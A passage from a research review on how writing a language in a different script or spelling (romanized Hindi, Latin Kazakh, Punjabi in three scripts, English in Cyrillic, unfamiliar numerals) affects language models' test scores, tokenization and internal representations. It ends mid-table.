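| Uyghur, Arabic | not covered | 70.8% | 56.1% | 42.2% |
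| Uyghur, Latin | not covered | 64.5% | 53.4% | 36.0% |
| Uzbek, Latin | 617 million | 68.6% | 50.4% | 36.9% |
| Uzbek, Cyrillic | 492 million | 67.9% | 51.1% | 39.4% |

Nearly all Uyghur text is in Arabic script. So in Kazakh, Crimean Tatar and Uyghur, all three models did better in the script with more text. A general advantage for the Latin alphabet can't explain this, because the models did better in Latin only for Crimean Tatar. In Uzbek, which has similar amounts of text in each script, the differences are small and don't consistently favor either one. With about 700 questions, they could be due to chance.

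The models lost surprisingly little when Kazakh was written in Latin script instead of Cyrillic. Claude's score fell by 4.7 points and Gemma's by 12.2, even though FineWeb2 has 1.8 billion words of Kazakh in Cyrillic and none in Latin. Since guessing would score 25%, Claude kept about 92% of its advantage over guessing and Gemma about 64%.

The models had probably still trained on some Latin Kazakh. When they replied to the Latin questions, Google's language detector often labelled their Kazakh as Tatar, and a similar mistake in sorting web pages would file Latin Kazakh under another language. Models can also draw on Turkish, Azerbaijani and Uzbek, related languages which have plenty of Latin-script text. Formulas and numerals look the same in both scripts, which makes some of the maths and science questions easier to follow. The small loss therefore shows that a model can handle a rare written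 form when it has learned the letters and related languages use them, but not that an unfamiliar script would cause as small a loss.

In Crimean Tatar, Claude's gap between the scripts was 13.9 points, about three times its gap in Kazakh, even though FineWeb2 has some text in both scripts. One likely reason is the influence of Turkish, which is closely related and uses the Latin alphabet. Crimean Tatar has little text in either script, so models probably depend heavily on Turkish, and almost all their replies to Crimean Tatar questions mixed the two languages. Writing Crimean Tatar in Cyrillic removes the tokens it shares with Turkish, so token sharing may explain as much of this gap as exposure to the written form does.

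The general pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o did about equally well on Uyghur in both scripts, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 41.3% in Latin script but only 28.5% in Arabic script. That Arabic-script score is suspiciously low, because the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.0% on the same questions and Llama 3.3 70B scored 45.6%. A more specific failure, such as answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read, may have lowered the score. The gap between scripts may therefore not be evidence that script exposure affects performance.

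Transliterated text can also differ from what people actually write in a script. *KazakhOCR* (2026), a test of how well models read Kazakh in images, notes that fixed rules can convert Kazakh perfectly between scripts, but that the result is a poor substitute for authentic text because Cyrillic and Arabic texts differ culturally. For example, a transliterated exam question may be spelled correctly but use words that rarely appear in that script.

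Tokenizers show much the same pattern as the TUMLU scores. In *Beyond Two Bytes per Letter*, Dobrovolskyi (2026) ran word lists in five languages through GPT-4o's tokenizer in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Although a Cyrillic letter takes twice as many bytes as a plain Latin one, each language needed fewer tokens in the script that dominates its web pages: Cyrillic for Ukrainian and Kazakh, Latin for Serbian, Azerbaijani and Moldovan. On most current tokenizers, converting Ukrainian to Latin letters raised the number of tokens by 2% to 19%, because they had learned merges for Ukrainian words in Cyrillic. Dobrovolskyi judged which script dominates each language's web pages without measuring it, but few people would dispute the judgments for Kazakh and Ukrainian.

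### Punjabi in three scripts

Punjabi allows a stronger test of script exposure. People in India write it mainly in Gurmukhi, a script that hardly any other language uses. People in Pakistan write it in Shahmukhi, a form of the Perso-Arabic script used for Urdu and Persian. Many Punjabi speakers abroad and online use Latin letters. If script exposure determined performance, models should do best on Punjabi in Latin letters and worst on Punjabi in Gurmukhi.

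PuMVR is a set of multiple-choice questions about images, with each question written in all three scripts. *Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026) describes a version with 375 questions. *Not Truly Multilingual* (Singh, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) expands the set to 1,000 but still tests the models on only 375, and it reports the same scores. The table gives averages over ten models on the 375-question version.

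| | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the image | 76.3% | 68.6% | 74.1% |
| Without the image | 55.2% | 50.9% | 48.2% |

Eight of the ten models did best in Gurmukhi. Singh and colleagues report that the gap between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi in the 1,000-item version is statistically significant for eight models. The gap was largest for Llama 3.2 11B, at 16 points. GPT-4o scored 90.9% in Gurmukhi, 86.7% in Shahmukhi and 86.9% in Latin letters.

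Adding the image cut the average gap between Latin letters and Gurmukhi from 7 points to 2. Without the image, Latin letters had the lowest score of the three scripts. Both versions conclude that images raise scores without closing the gap between scripts, which is true of Shahmukhi but doesn't reflect how much the gap narrowed for Latin letters. A model can often work out the answer from the picture even if it has understood only part of the question, so tests with images probably understate how much harder romanized Punjabi is to read.

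Gurmukhi probably leads because Punjabi has more web text in Gurmukhi than in the other scripts, though neither version measures how much. The 1,000-item version lists uneven training data and tokenizer coverage as possible causes of the gaps. The way the team wrote the questions may also have contributed. According to the 375-item version, they wrote them first in Gurmukhi and Latin letters and then translated them into Shahmukhi, so the Shahmukhi questions may read less naturally.

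On average, models answered only 53.8% of the questions correctly in all three scripts. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of changing scripts, because a model can also change its answer when a question is reworded in the same script, and neither version tests for this.

### Romanized Hindi, Malayalam and Telugu

India has the largest body of evidence on romanized text, and most of it shows that models do worse when Indian languages are written in Latin letters. *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models understand implied meaning. In one Hindi item, a mother enters her son's room at eleven in the morning and asks whether it is a holiday, meaning that he should get up. On the multiple-choice questions, five models averaged 76.5% when Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were written in their native scripts, and 70.6% when they were written in Latin letters.

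The size of the difference varied widely. Qwen3 32B scored 23 points higher on Malayalam in its native script, but slightly lower on Punjabi. Command-A scored 17.8 points higher on Tamil in its native script and the same on Hindi in both scripts. These figures come from very few questions. Judging by the scores, Tamil had only about 45 multiple-choice questions, so 17.8 points is a difference of eight answers. The average over all languages and models is more reliable than any individual gap.

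Fewer tokens did not make romanized text easier for models. Singh and colleagues used Latin letters for most of VakyArth partly because earlier work had found that romanizing Indian languages cuts the number of tokens to between a quarter and a half. That saving may be smaller with newer tokenizers, which have more vocabulary for Indian scripts. But if long token sequences were the main obstacle, models should have done no worse on the romanized questions.

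In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) asked models to sort 3,153 WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal and newborn health organisation into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information to tell. In the organisation's data, 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. But widely used multilingual tests such as XQuAD and MLQA contain no romanized text, as *The Invisible Gap* (2026) points out.

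The strongest models had F1 scores 1 to 8 points lower on romanized messages than on those in native script. The gap varied by language and reached 24 points for one model in Nepali. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, also lost nearly 7 points. Both PuMVR papers cite this study for a loss of 5 to 12 points, which doesn't match the study's current version. Models often labeled clear romanized messages as too vague. This happened with 25% of the romanized non-emergency messages, compared with 13% of those in native script.

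In real messages, different people write in each script and may ask about different things, so a gap in scores may not come from the script itself. Khullar and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o translate 453 English health questions into each language in both scripts. The romanized versions still scored 5.4 points lower on average. The team concludes that the script causes the gap, but GPT-4o's romanized translations may also have been worse, since models seem to handle romanized text less well.

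In another experiment, the team used GPT-4o to convert the real romanized messages before asking for a decision. The table gives F1 scores in percent.

| Messages | GPT-4o | Qwen3 80B |
|---|---|---|
| In native script | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized, as people wrote them | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, then converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Romanized, then translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |

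Conversion removed nearly all of the gap. In the GPT-4o column, the same model both converted the messages and judged them. It could evidently read the romanized text well enough to rewrite it, but it judged the messages better when it converted them first, in a separate step.

How much a model understands also depends on the language. The team used GPT-5.1 to check the reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, and classify whether each wrong answer on the romanized health questions came from misunderstanding the text. It attributed 8% of the errors in Hindi and 69% of those in Telugu to misunderstanding. When the team kept only questions that the model had apparently understood in both scripts, it still scored 3.9 points lower on the romanized versions. GPT-5.1's classifications are an imperfect measure of understanding, so some of the remaining errors may be misunderstandings that it missed.

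### Why are Latin letters a disadvantage in Hindi?

Romanized Hindi is usually no easier for language models than Hindi in Devanagari, even though Latin is the script they are trained on most. This suggests that familiar letters alone are not enough to make a language easier for a model.

Differences in exposure to each written form can explain why a model does worse in one script than the other. News, books and official documents in Hindi are mostly in Devanagari, while people use romanized Hindi largely in private messages, which seldom end up in training data. A model may handle Latin letters very well but have had little training on Hindi words spelled with them. The same explanation fits Latin Kazakh, Cyrillic Crimean Tatar and romanized Punjabi.

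Another problem is that romanized Hindi has no standard spelling. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) describes how a single phrase can take many forms depending on the writer's habits, sense of the pronunciation and typing speed, and says that no large, well-organised collection captures them. Khullar and colleagues quote a message that spells the Hindi word for "what" as both *kya* and *ky*, though the word has one standard spelling in Devanagari.

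These explanations overlap, since spelling variation leaves fewer examples of each spelling. If the training data contains a romanized word 1,000 times in four equally common spellings, the model encounters each spelling only 250 times. If variation is the whole problem, the model should no longer perform worse on romanized text once everyone spells it the same way, but if the problem is a lack of romanized text, it should still perform worse.

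The Turkic results favour exposure to the written form as the explanation. A program transliterated those questions by rule, so the spelling was consistent, and models still did worse in the rarer script. In Crimean Tatar, they did worse in Cyrillic, so casual romanization can't be the cause there. Models can therefore do worse in one script without any variation in spelling, though variation may well add to the loss.

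The medical study suggests that inconsistent spelling does add to the difficulty. GPT-4o's romanized translations are probably spelled more consistently than the real messages, which thousands of different people wrote. In Hindi and Punjabi, the gap between scripts was smaller on the translations than on the real messages. In Kannada and Telugu, it was large on both. Possibly, models handle romanized Hindi fairly well and make errors mainly on unusual spellings, but have had too little romanized Telugu in training to handle it well in any spelling. The real messages also differ from the translations in content, so this comparison can't confirm that explanation.

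Familiar tokens may even mislead a model. The Hindi word for "I" is usually romanized as *main*, which is also an English word, so the model has to infer the language from context. None of these studies measured how often models confuse such words.

On balance, the evidence suggests that written-form exposure usually determines which script gets the better score. Script exposure still matters because it limits how poorly a model does in the weaker form. Latin Kazakh, for example, would probably be far harder if its letters were also new to the model. A cleaner test would give a model the same romanized questions in one consistent spelling and in people's varied spellings, and measure how much of each was in its training text. Experiments with artificial respelling come closer to this because researchers can choose a written form that the model has never encountered.

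### Do models treat the two forms as one language?

Test scores show whether a model does worse in one script, but not whether it connects the two forms internally. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) investigated this with Serbian, whose Cyrillic and Latin letters correspond almost exactly one to one. Karne reports that the two versions of a sentence have the same words but share no tokens.

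Karne used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. For each pair of sentences, Karne compared the sets of active features:

overlap = features active for both sentences / features active for either sentence

The result is 0 if the sentences share no features and 1 if they share all of them. The table gives averages over five Gemma 3 models. As an illustration, the last column assumes that each sentence activates 100 features.

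| Sentences compared | Overlap | Shared features out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Same Serbian sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 | 73 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | about 0.54 | 70 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 | 64 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences, different scripts | 0.28 | 44 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 | 32 |

Changing the script altered the active features slightly less than changing the wording did. The same sentence in both scripts shared more active features than unrelated sentences did, and this gap was much wider in large models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, the overlap was 0.50 for the same sentence and about 0.42 for unrelated sentences. In the largest, with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.65 and about 0.21.

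This is good evidence that large Gemma models connect the two forms of Serbian, though it comes from only 30 sets of sentences. It may not apply to other languages, because Serbian has plenty of text in both scripts. In that respect it resembles Uzbek, where changing the script hardly affected scores. Kazakh would be a harder test. Karne also didn't measure whether the shared features help a model answer questions, so a model could still be less accurate in one script even if the overlap is large.

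In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied what determines which script a model writes in. They used the logit lens, which shows what word pieces a model would produce if it stopped partway through its layers. When Llama 2 13B converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, the romanized pieces *ka*, *adu* and *va* appeared in the later layers before the Devanagari output. Romanized pieces also appeared in other models and with other scripts, though only at some steps.

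The team then tried to change the script of a model's output without changing its meaning. They recorded models' internal activity on sentences in native script and on romanized versions of them, and calculated the average difference. Adding this difference to a model's internal activity as it wrote made it switch scripts and left the meaning largely intact. For example, a model that received a Hindi question in Devanagari gave its advice on time management in romanized Hindi. They calculated the difference only from Hindi and Arabic sentences, but adding it also turned Greek, Thai and Cyrillic output into Latin letters.

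In Llama 3.1 8B, much of this control comes from a few attention heads, which pass information between tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the model 70 romanized Hindi prompts and replaced the activity of five of these heads with activity recorded while the model processed the same prompts in Devanagari. The model then answered all 70 in Devanagari. Replacing the activity of five randomly chosen heads never had this effect. Switching off ten of the important heads made the model answer 20% of Devanagari prompts in Latin letters, but never made it answer romanized prompts in Devanagari. The team concludes that Latin is the default script and that models need specific components to write in any other.

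So models seem to process a sentence's meaning partly separately from its script. Most of the evidence that they favour Latin letters comes from writing, whereas the tests in Hindi and Malayalam depend on reading. This difference may explain why models have trouble with romanized Hindi despite that preference. The romanized pieces also appeared more often when models converted words between scripts than in earlier experiments with translation or filling in missing words. A model can pass through Latin letters while writing a familiar Devanagari word and still fail to recognise that word when someone types it in an unusual spelling.

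## What happens when only the spelling or script is made unfamiliar?

People do write Hindi in Latin letters and Crimean Tatar in Cyrillic, so a model may have trained on some text in either form. Only its developer could find out how much. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing models on written forms that almost nobody uses.

One approach is to respell a language the model handles well, such as by writing English in Cyrillic letters. The model's training data includes an enormous amount of English and a lot of Cyrillic text, but almost no English in Cyrillic. If scores drop, the cause can't be a lack of English training data or unfamiliar letters.

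The other approach is to invent a language and explain it in the prompt. The model has trained on none of it in any script, so if the model does better when the language is written in Latin letters than in Cyrillic ones, the amount of training text in that language can't be the reason. The scripts still differ in how much text from other languages the model has seen in them, and in how the tokenizer splits them.

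### Translating between invented languages

Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, used a program to generate pairs of languages. Each pair comes with a grammar whose rules give the word order in both languages and match their words. For example, one rule pairs the verb *rofxew* with *tuvrol*, and two others pair the name *sirlob* with *zatpuj* and the name *livhuj* with *vacfaq*. The model receives the whole grammar and must translate the sentence *sirlob rofxew livhuj*. If both languages have the same word order, the only correct answer is *zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq*.

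The first language was always written in Latin letters. The second was written in plain Latin letters, Latin letters with accents, Cyrillic, Hebrew, or Hebrew with vowel marks, which everyday Hebrew text leaves out. The grammars had between 46 and 8,026 rules, and the sentences ranged from a few words to several dozen. The team tested three sizes of GPT-5 and three of Gemma 3, and counted a translation as correct only if it matched the right answer exactly. The table averages the results over grammar sizes.

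| Script of the translation | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 12B, three smallest grammars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | 69% | 53% | 24% |
| Latin with accents | 69% | 53% | 24% |
| Cyrillic | 63% | 52% | 26% |
| Hebrew | 64% | 42% | 34% |
| Hebrew with vowel marks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Petty and colleagues conclude that models do best in Latin script, worse in Cyrillic and worse still in Hebrew. GPT-5 mini's results fit that order, but GPT-5 did about equally well in Cyrillic and Hebrew, and Gemma did best in Hebrew. On the larger grammars, Gemma got nothing right in any script.

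GPT-5's disadvantage of five or six points outside Latin script is probably real. The team repeated the plain Latin condition in an experiment on word order, and GPT-5 averaged 70%, almost the same as before. Results for a single grammar size are less reliable, since they differed by up to 7.5 points between the two runs. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both dropped to about 80% in Cyrillic with 66 rules, though both scored above 90% with 106. Perhaps the invented vocabulary for the 66-rule grammar happened to contain words that are easy to confuse.

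Another weakness of the design is that the two languages look alike only in Latin script, so the disadvantage of Cyrillic and Hebrew could come from switching scripts during a task. Translating from one Cyrillic language into another would show whether Cyrillic itself is the problem. In any case, script matters much less here than the size of the grammar. GPT-5's score in plain Latin letters fell from 99% with the smallest grammar to 21% with the largest.

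### Does exact matching exaggerate the effect?

In sentences of about six words, GPT-5 scored 80% in Latin script and 78% in Hebrew. At about 34 words, it scored 63% and 51%. Exact matching can produce a widening gap like this even if the model is only slightly worse at each word. If it gets each word right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets a whole sentence of *n* words right with probability:

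*p*^*n*

When *n* is 34, a *p* of 98.7% gives a sentence accuracy of 64%, and a *p* of 98.1% gives 52%. A difference of about half a percentage point per word becomes 12 points per sentence. This is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent, but the chrF++ scores, which give partial credit for matching characters and words, are consistent with it. On the longest sentences, GPT-5 scored 95% in Latin script and 90% in Hebrew script.

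Petty and colleagues prefer exact matching because wrong translations score highly on softer measures. That is a good reason to use exact matching to judge whether a translation is usable, but the method makes the difference between scripts look larger than the difference in how well the model handles each word.

The zero for Hebrew with vowel marks probably has a different cause. With the smallest grammar, GPT-5 got 99.6% of the sentences right in Hebrew without the marks and none with them. Its chrF++ score with the marks was 50%, compared with 49% for GPT-5 mini and 43% for Gemma 3 12B, a far weaker model. Because models of such different ability scored so similarly, something is probably making nearly every answer wrong in the same way.

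The models could have scored zero even if they chose the right words. They may have left out the marks, which would prevent any exact match even if the consonants were right. Or they may have put the marks in a different order. A Hebrew letter can carry more than one mark, and a computer can store the marks in different orders that look identical on the page. A program that compares texts character by character will treat these as different unless it first puts the marks in a standard order, and the paper doesn't mention this step.

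### English in Cyrillic letters

A test with English is closer to ordinary use. In *CyrillicQA*, Thureck and Rüdian (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the 790 questions of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Each question had two possible answers. They asked every question in normal spelling, in the International Phonetic Alphabet (the symbols that dictionaries use to show pronunciation) and in Cyrillic. In Cyrillic, *Luke, I am your father*, a famous misquotation from *Star Wars*, became *Лук, Аи эм юр фадар*. They wrote the instructions in the same spelling as the question, and the model replied with a single digit.

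| Written form | Accuracy | Tokens per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | 91.1% | about 70 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 90.5% | about 240 |
| Cyrillic | 82.9% | about 120 |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-5.2 kept about 80% of its advantage over guessing in Cyrillic and almost all of it in the phonetic alphabet, without writing out any reasoning. A model can evidently follow English in a spelling it has hardly trained on.

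The token counts also help test whether long token sequences explain the gap between languages. The phonetic version used about twice as many tokens as the Cyrillic one and more than three times as many as normal spelling, yet accuracy barely changed. The extra tokens therefore did little harm, at least for short questions.

Thureck and Rüdian suggest that Cyrillic did worse because models store some of their knowledge separately for each writing system. But the two respellings differ in other ways. The phonetic alphabet borrows many of its symbols from the Latin one, so *Luke* becomes *luk*, and dictionaries and encyclopedias contain a fair amount of English written in it. The Cyrillic version also loses information. It writes the *th* of *Darth* as an ordinary *t*, and by the same rules *three* and *tree* both become *три*, which is also the Russian word for "three". Ambiguous words may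 therefore account for some of the eight points.

TruthfulQA has also been public for years, and GPT-5.2 may have trained on it. Recognising a familiar question that has been respelled is easier than understanding a new one, so the test may overstate how well models read respelled English.

### Arithmetic in other numerals

A number can be written in different symbols without changing its value or the order of its digits. In Hindi, for example, 1729 can be written as १७२९. In *1,729 vs. १७२९*, Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B on 336 arithmetic problems, written in ordinary digits and in 20 other numeral systems.

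The models could usually interpret the symbols. They named the script correctly about 95% of the time and converted numbers into ordinary digits with an average accuracy between 77% (Llama) and 92% (Claude). In 18 of the 20 numeral systems, Claude converted every test number correctly. But when the models calculated with the unfamiliar digits, accuracy fell by 66% to 87% on average, depending on the model.

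Claude could read the digits and do arithmetic, but it often failed when it had to do both at once. GPT-4o had a similar difficulty with romanized medical messages, which it judged better after converting them in a separate step. The arithmetic test did not allow such a step, because the models had to reply with only the answer. They also had to use the same numerals as the question, so a correct result in ordinary digits would count as wrong. The large drop therefore combines errors in reading, calculating and writing.

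Reddy and colleagues used regression to separate the effect of script from the effect of token count. They left out Gemini and five numeral systems, including N'Ko, because the scores were too close to zero. Each additional token per digit lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 18%. With token count held constant, Devanagari digits lowered the odds by 86% and Tamil digits by 97%. Most of the penalty must therefore come from something other than longer token sequences.

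Exposure to the digits is a plausible explanation for the differences in penalty. The team counted digits in samples from four large text collections. Perso-Arabic digits made up 12% of the total and had the smallest penalty, while Devanagari digits made up 9% and had the next smallest. Across the 15 systems in the regression, the rank correlation between a system's share of the digits and its score is about 0.7.

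Chinese numerals had the largest penalty, even though models train on a great deal of Chinese. Most numbers in Chinese text are in ordinary digits, and Chinese numerals made up only 0.3% of the digits in the samples. So exposure to a language, or even to its script, doesn't guarantee exposure to every written form in it. Chinese numerals also have separate characters for ten, hundred and ten thousand, so a model can't convert them by swapping digits one for one.

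The most helpful change to the prompt was adding a list that matched each unfamiliar digit to an ordinary one. Writing words such as "divided by" in a language that uses the numerals also helped, but naming the script made no noticeable difference. Reddy and colleagues write that such prompts can greatly narrow the gap, though their regression suggests a more modest effect. The version with the list multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.8, which would raise a success rate of 20% to 31%.

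### Changing only the punctuation of numbers

In a second experiment, Reddy and colleagues kept ordinary digits and changed only the separators. For example, 922,436.38 became 922.436,38, as in much of Europe. When the models could answer in any format, most did nearly as well as with plain numbers, although Gemini did badly.

When the models had to answer in the same format as the question, their odds of being right fell by more than half. The problems were the same, so the drop came either from writing the answer in that format or from a lack of information about how to write it. Describing the separators in the prompt brought the odds almost back to their earlier level. Two worked examples raised them to more than five times that level, so the models could produce the format when given examples of it.

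The European format, which separates groups of digits with full stops, was the hardest of the six. Such groups are common in training text, but many are internet addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which are not used in arithmetic. A format can therefore be common in training text and still be unfamiliar for a particular task.

### Linguistics puzzles in five alphabets

An older paper, *Linguini* (Sánchez, Alastruey and colleagues, 2024), seems to show that script hardly matters. It collects puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school pupils. Each puzzle gives words or sentences in a little-known language with translations, and the solver must work out the rules and apply them to new examples. Because the puzzle supplies all the necessary information, its script should make little difference to a solver who relies on reasoning alone.

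Sánchez and colleagues took 16 puzzles on which Claude 3 Opus had scored at least 75% and replaced the Latin letters with those of four other alphabets. In 13 of the 16, the model did at least as well in one or more of the new alphabets as in Latin. They take this as evidence that the model relies on the information in the puzzle rather than on earlier knowledge of the language.

The figure of 13 compares one attempt in Latin with the best of four attempts in other alphabets. Counting each alphabet separately gives a different picture:

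| Alphabet | Average score | Puzzles with a score at least as high as in Latin |
|---|---|---|
| Latin | 86% | |
| Greek | 65% | 8 of 16 |
| Georgian | 63% | 6 of 16 |
| Cyrillic | 56% | 8 of 16 |
| Armenian | 39% | 4 of 16 |

If success in one alphabet were independent of success in the others, the chance that at least one of them would match Latin on a given puzzle would be:

1 − (8/16 × 8/16 × 10/16 × 12/16) ≈ 0.88

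That is about 14 of the 16 puzzles, so four alphabets that match Latin half the time or less can easily produce a result like 13 of 16. Average scores are substantially lower in all four.

But the averages probably exaggerate that loss, because the team chose puzzles that the model had done well on in Latin script, and some of those scores must have been lucky. A second attempt in Latin script would probably have produced a lower average too. The results also don't follow the amount of text in each script, since Cyrillic, by far the most common of the four, came third.

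One puzzle is about Georgian, a language that Claude had probably been trained on. Claude scored 80% on it in Latin letters and 100% in Georgian ones, but 13% in Cyrillic, 7% in Greek and 0% in Armenian. This is only one puzzle, but the scores suggest that knowledge of Georgian helped only when the words were written in a familiar form.

### Respelling within one alphabet

*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests this possibility on a larger scale. It takes 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and respells each in up to six ways by exchanging letters and letter combinations. Most of the puzzles stay in the same script, so the words become unrecognisable but the script is as familiar to the model as before.

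Swapping letters at random would spoil many puzzles. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i* and *-suz* after *o* or *u*. A respelling that broke the link between these vowels would hide the pattern the solver has to find. Specialists therefore wrote rules for each puzzle that preserve such relationships, and two olympiad medallists confirmed that a sample of the new versions could still be solved by the same steps.

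The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, but no model scored above 48% on the respelled ones. Scores fell more for languages with more resources, as expected if respelling keeps models from using what they know of a language. If unfamiliar spelling alone caused the drop, scores should have fallen about as much for languages the models hardly knew.

Khouja and colleagues also removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case, it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. Respelling also lowered scores on still-unpublished puzzles from 2025, so the models weren't just remembering answers to old puzzles.

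Unfamiliar spelling may itself be a small handicap. In a trial, 172 people each received either an original or a respelled puzzle, and performance was 5.7% lower on the respelled ones. The trial used only six fairly easy puzzles, so it can't show how much of the models' drop in performance has the same cause.

### What does a strange spelling take away?

The *LingOly-TOO* results make the other respelling tests harder to interpret. Writing English in Cyrillic changes the script, but it also gives every word a new spelling. If GPT-5.2 does worse, the cause may be the Cyrillic letters or just the unfamiliar spellings. Researchers could separate these by testing two versions of the same questions, one in Cyrillic and one with the Latin letters swapped for each other. If scores fall equally on both, the script adds nothing to the effect of the new spelling.

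The invented languages avoid this problem because their words are equally new in every script. But they give the model almost nothing to understand. It mainly has to find the right words in a long list and copy them, so the results measure how reliably it writes unfamiliar strings of characters. They can't show whether it would reason worse about a news story in Hebrew.

A change of script seems to hurt models' reading less than their writing. In *CyrillicQA*, models had to answer only with a digit, and their performance dropped moderately. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) reports that models did almost as well with romanized Russian as with Russian in Cyrillic. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of research on transliteration, describes a similar difference inside models. Models represent the meaning of a text the same way whether it is romanized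 or in its native script, but when they write in Latin letters, the intended words appear in earlier layers than when they write in the native script. Romanized text is common in some languages, so this may not hold for an entirely new spelling.

In all these tests, the model first sees the unfamiliar form in the prompt, after training. Models do train on Amharic in Ethiopic script, however, and can learn its words in that form, so a respelling test may exaggerate the disadvantage of a real language in an uncommon script. It could also understate that disadvantage, because a model reading English in Cyrillic can draw on what it learned from normal English, whereas a model training on Amharic has to learn the language itself through long sequences of tokens. Measuring this second effect requires changing the script before training begins.

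## What happens when models are trained on the same text in a different script?

Researchers can convert a collection of text to another script with a program, then train one model on the original and another on the converted version. Both models learn from the same sentences in the same languages, so neither has better training text.

Researchers usually romanize the text, or convert it to Latin letters, with a program that follows fixed rules. The program spells a word the same way every time, whereas people who type Hindi in Latin letters vary in how they spell it.

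### What still changes

Converting text to another script also changes its length in tokens. In *One Form to Transfer Them All*, Zhang, Jencks and colleagues (2026) used 21.7 billion words in eight languages, which came to 50 billion tokens in the original scripts and 33 billion in Latin letters. Training every model on 33 billion tokens would have covered only two thirds of the text in the original scripts. The team instead trained every model on all the text three times, which kept the text equal but took about 50% more computation for the original-script models.

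Romanization also removes some distinctions between words. *Scripts Through Time* gives the example of *shiwu*, which in romanized Chinese can stand for 食物, "food", or 时务, "current affairs". Words from different languages can also end up spelled the same, such as *miso*, which is a soybean paste in Japanese and means "half" in Greek.

Finally, each version of the text needs its own tokenizer. With the original scripts, a fixed-size vocabulary has to cover several alphabets. After romanization, every entry is in Latin letters and can be used for any of the languages.

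### Is it the letters, the words or the sounds?

Putting two languages in one script gives them the same letters and may also give them some of the same words. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects with 16 small models of 109 million parameters each. They trained each model on Wikipedia text in eight languages, with up to about 10 million words per language. They used four groups of languages, which were related or unrelated and normally written in one script or several. Each group's text was prepared in four forms: the original script, Latin letters, the International Phonetic Alphabet and a cipher.

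The cipher takes romanized text and shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, which differs for each language. With a shift of four, the English word *apple* becomes *ettpi*. The languages still share the same letters, but words that looked alike across languages no longer do. The cipher therefore exposes the model to a shared script without meaningful token sharing, while romanization provides both.

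These models are encoders, which learn by filling in missing words and are mostly used to label text rather than write it. The team fine-tuned them to find names, identify parts of speech and judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives percentage scores, averaged over the four groups, for languages absent from pretraining.

| Written form | Names | Parts of speech | Inference |
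|---|---|---|---|
| Original script | 66.4 | 78.8 | 57.6 |
| Phonetic alphabet | 69.1 | 87.9 | 61.0 |
| Cipher | 69.5 | 88.2 | 60.9 |
| Latin letters | 72.6 | 89.1 | 62.3 |

Romanization did best on every task. But the cipher alone produced half of the improvement in finding names and nearly all of it in identifying parts of speech, so familiar letters helped even when the words were scrambled.

Much of that benefit probably comes from the tokenizer. In this experiment, it replaced unfamiliar characters with an "unknown" token, which made some languages nearly unreadable to the model. When a model trained on French, Hindi, Russian and five other languages was tested on finding names in Amharic text, it scored 0.8% in Amharic script, 27% in cipher and 33% in Latin letters. Most current tokenizers break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead, so the gain from familiar letters alone would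 probably be smaller in a current model.

Going from cipher to romanization raised scores by a further one to three points, and this gain is more relevant to current models. Jung and colleagues attribute it to longer shared tokens. For example, the romanized Korean for "Canada" is *kaenada*, which shares *ada* with the English. Scores tended to be higher for languages that shared more long tokens with a pretraining language, and lower for those that shared many single letters. The number of tokens per word was only weakly related to scores.

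This explanation depends on the tokenizer more than the main results suggest. When the team switched to Unigram, which chooses vocabulary entries by probability instead of merging frequent pairs, the cipher scored 70% on names in one group of languages and romanization scored 66%. In the other group, romanization scored much higher than the cipher.

Sounds seem to matter less than spelling. The phonetic alphabet did no better than the cipher, perhaps because words that two languages spell alike can have different phonetic transcriptions, as *hotel* does in Spanish and English.

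In the languages the models were trained on, the script made hardly any difference. The average score for finding names was 79.2% in the original scripts and 79.8% in Latin letters.

### Do languages with plenty of text lose anything?

Romanization could still harm a language that has plenty of text and little to gain from other languages. Ebing, Keller and Glavaš (2026), in *One Script Instead of Hundreds*, tested this with Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese. They romanized the text with two programs, one that produces only plain letters and one that adds accents to keep more of the original distinctions, such as Chinese tones. They trained encoders of 149 million parameters, each on one language, with the same documents in every version.

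The table shows average scores over five tasks, which include classifying sentences by topic, finding names and judging inferences.

| Language | Original script | Plain letters | Letters with accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 80.3 | 80.7 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 81.0 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
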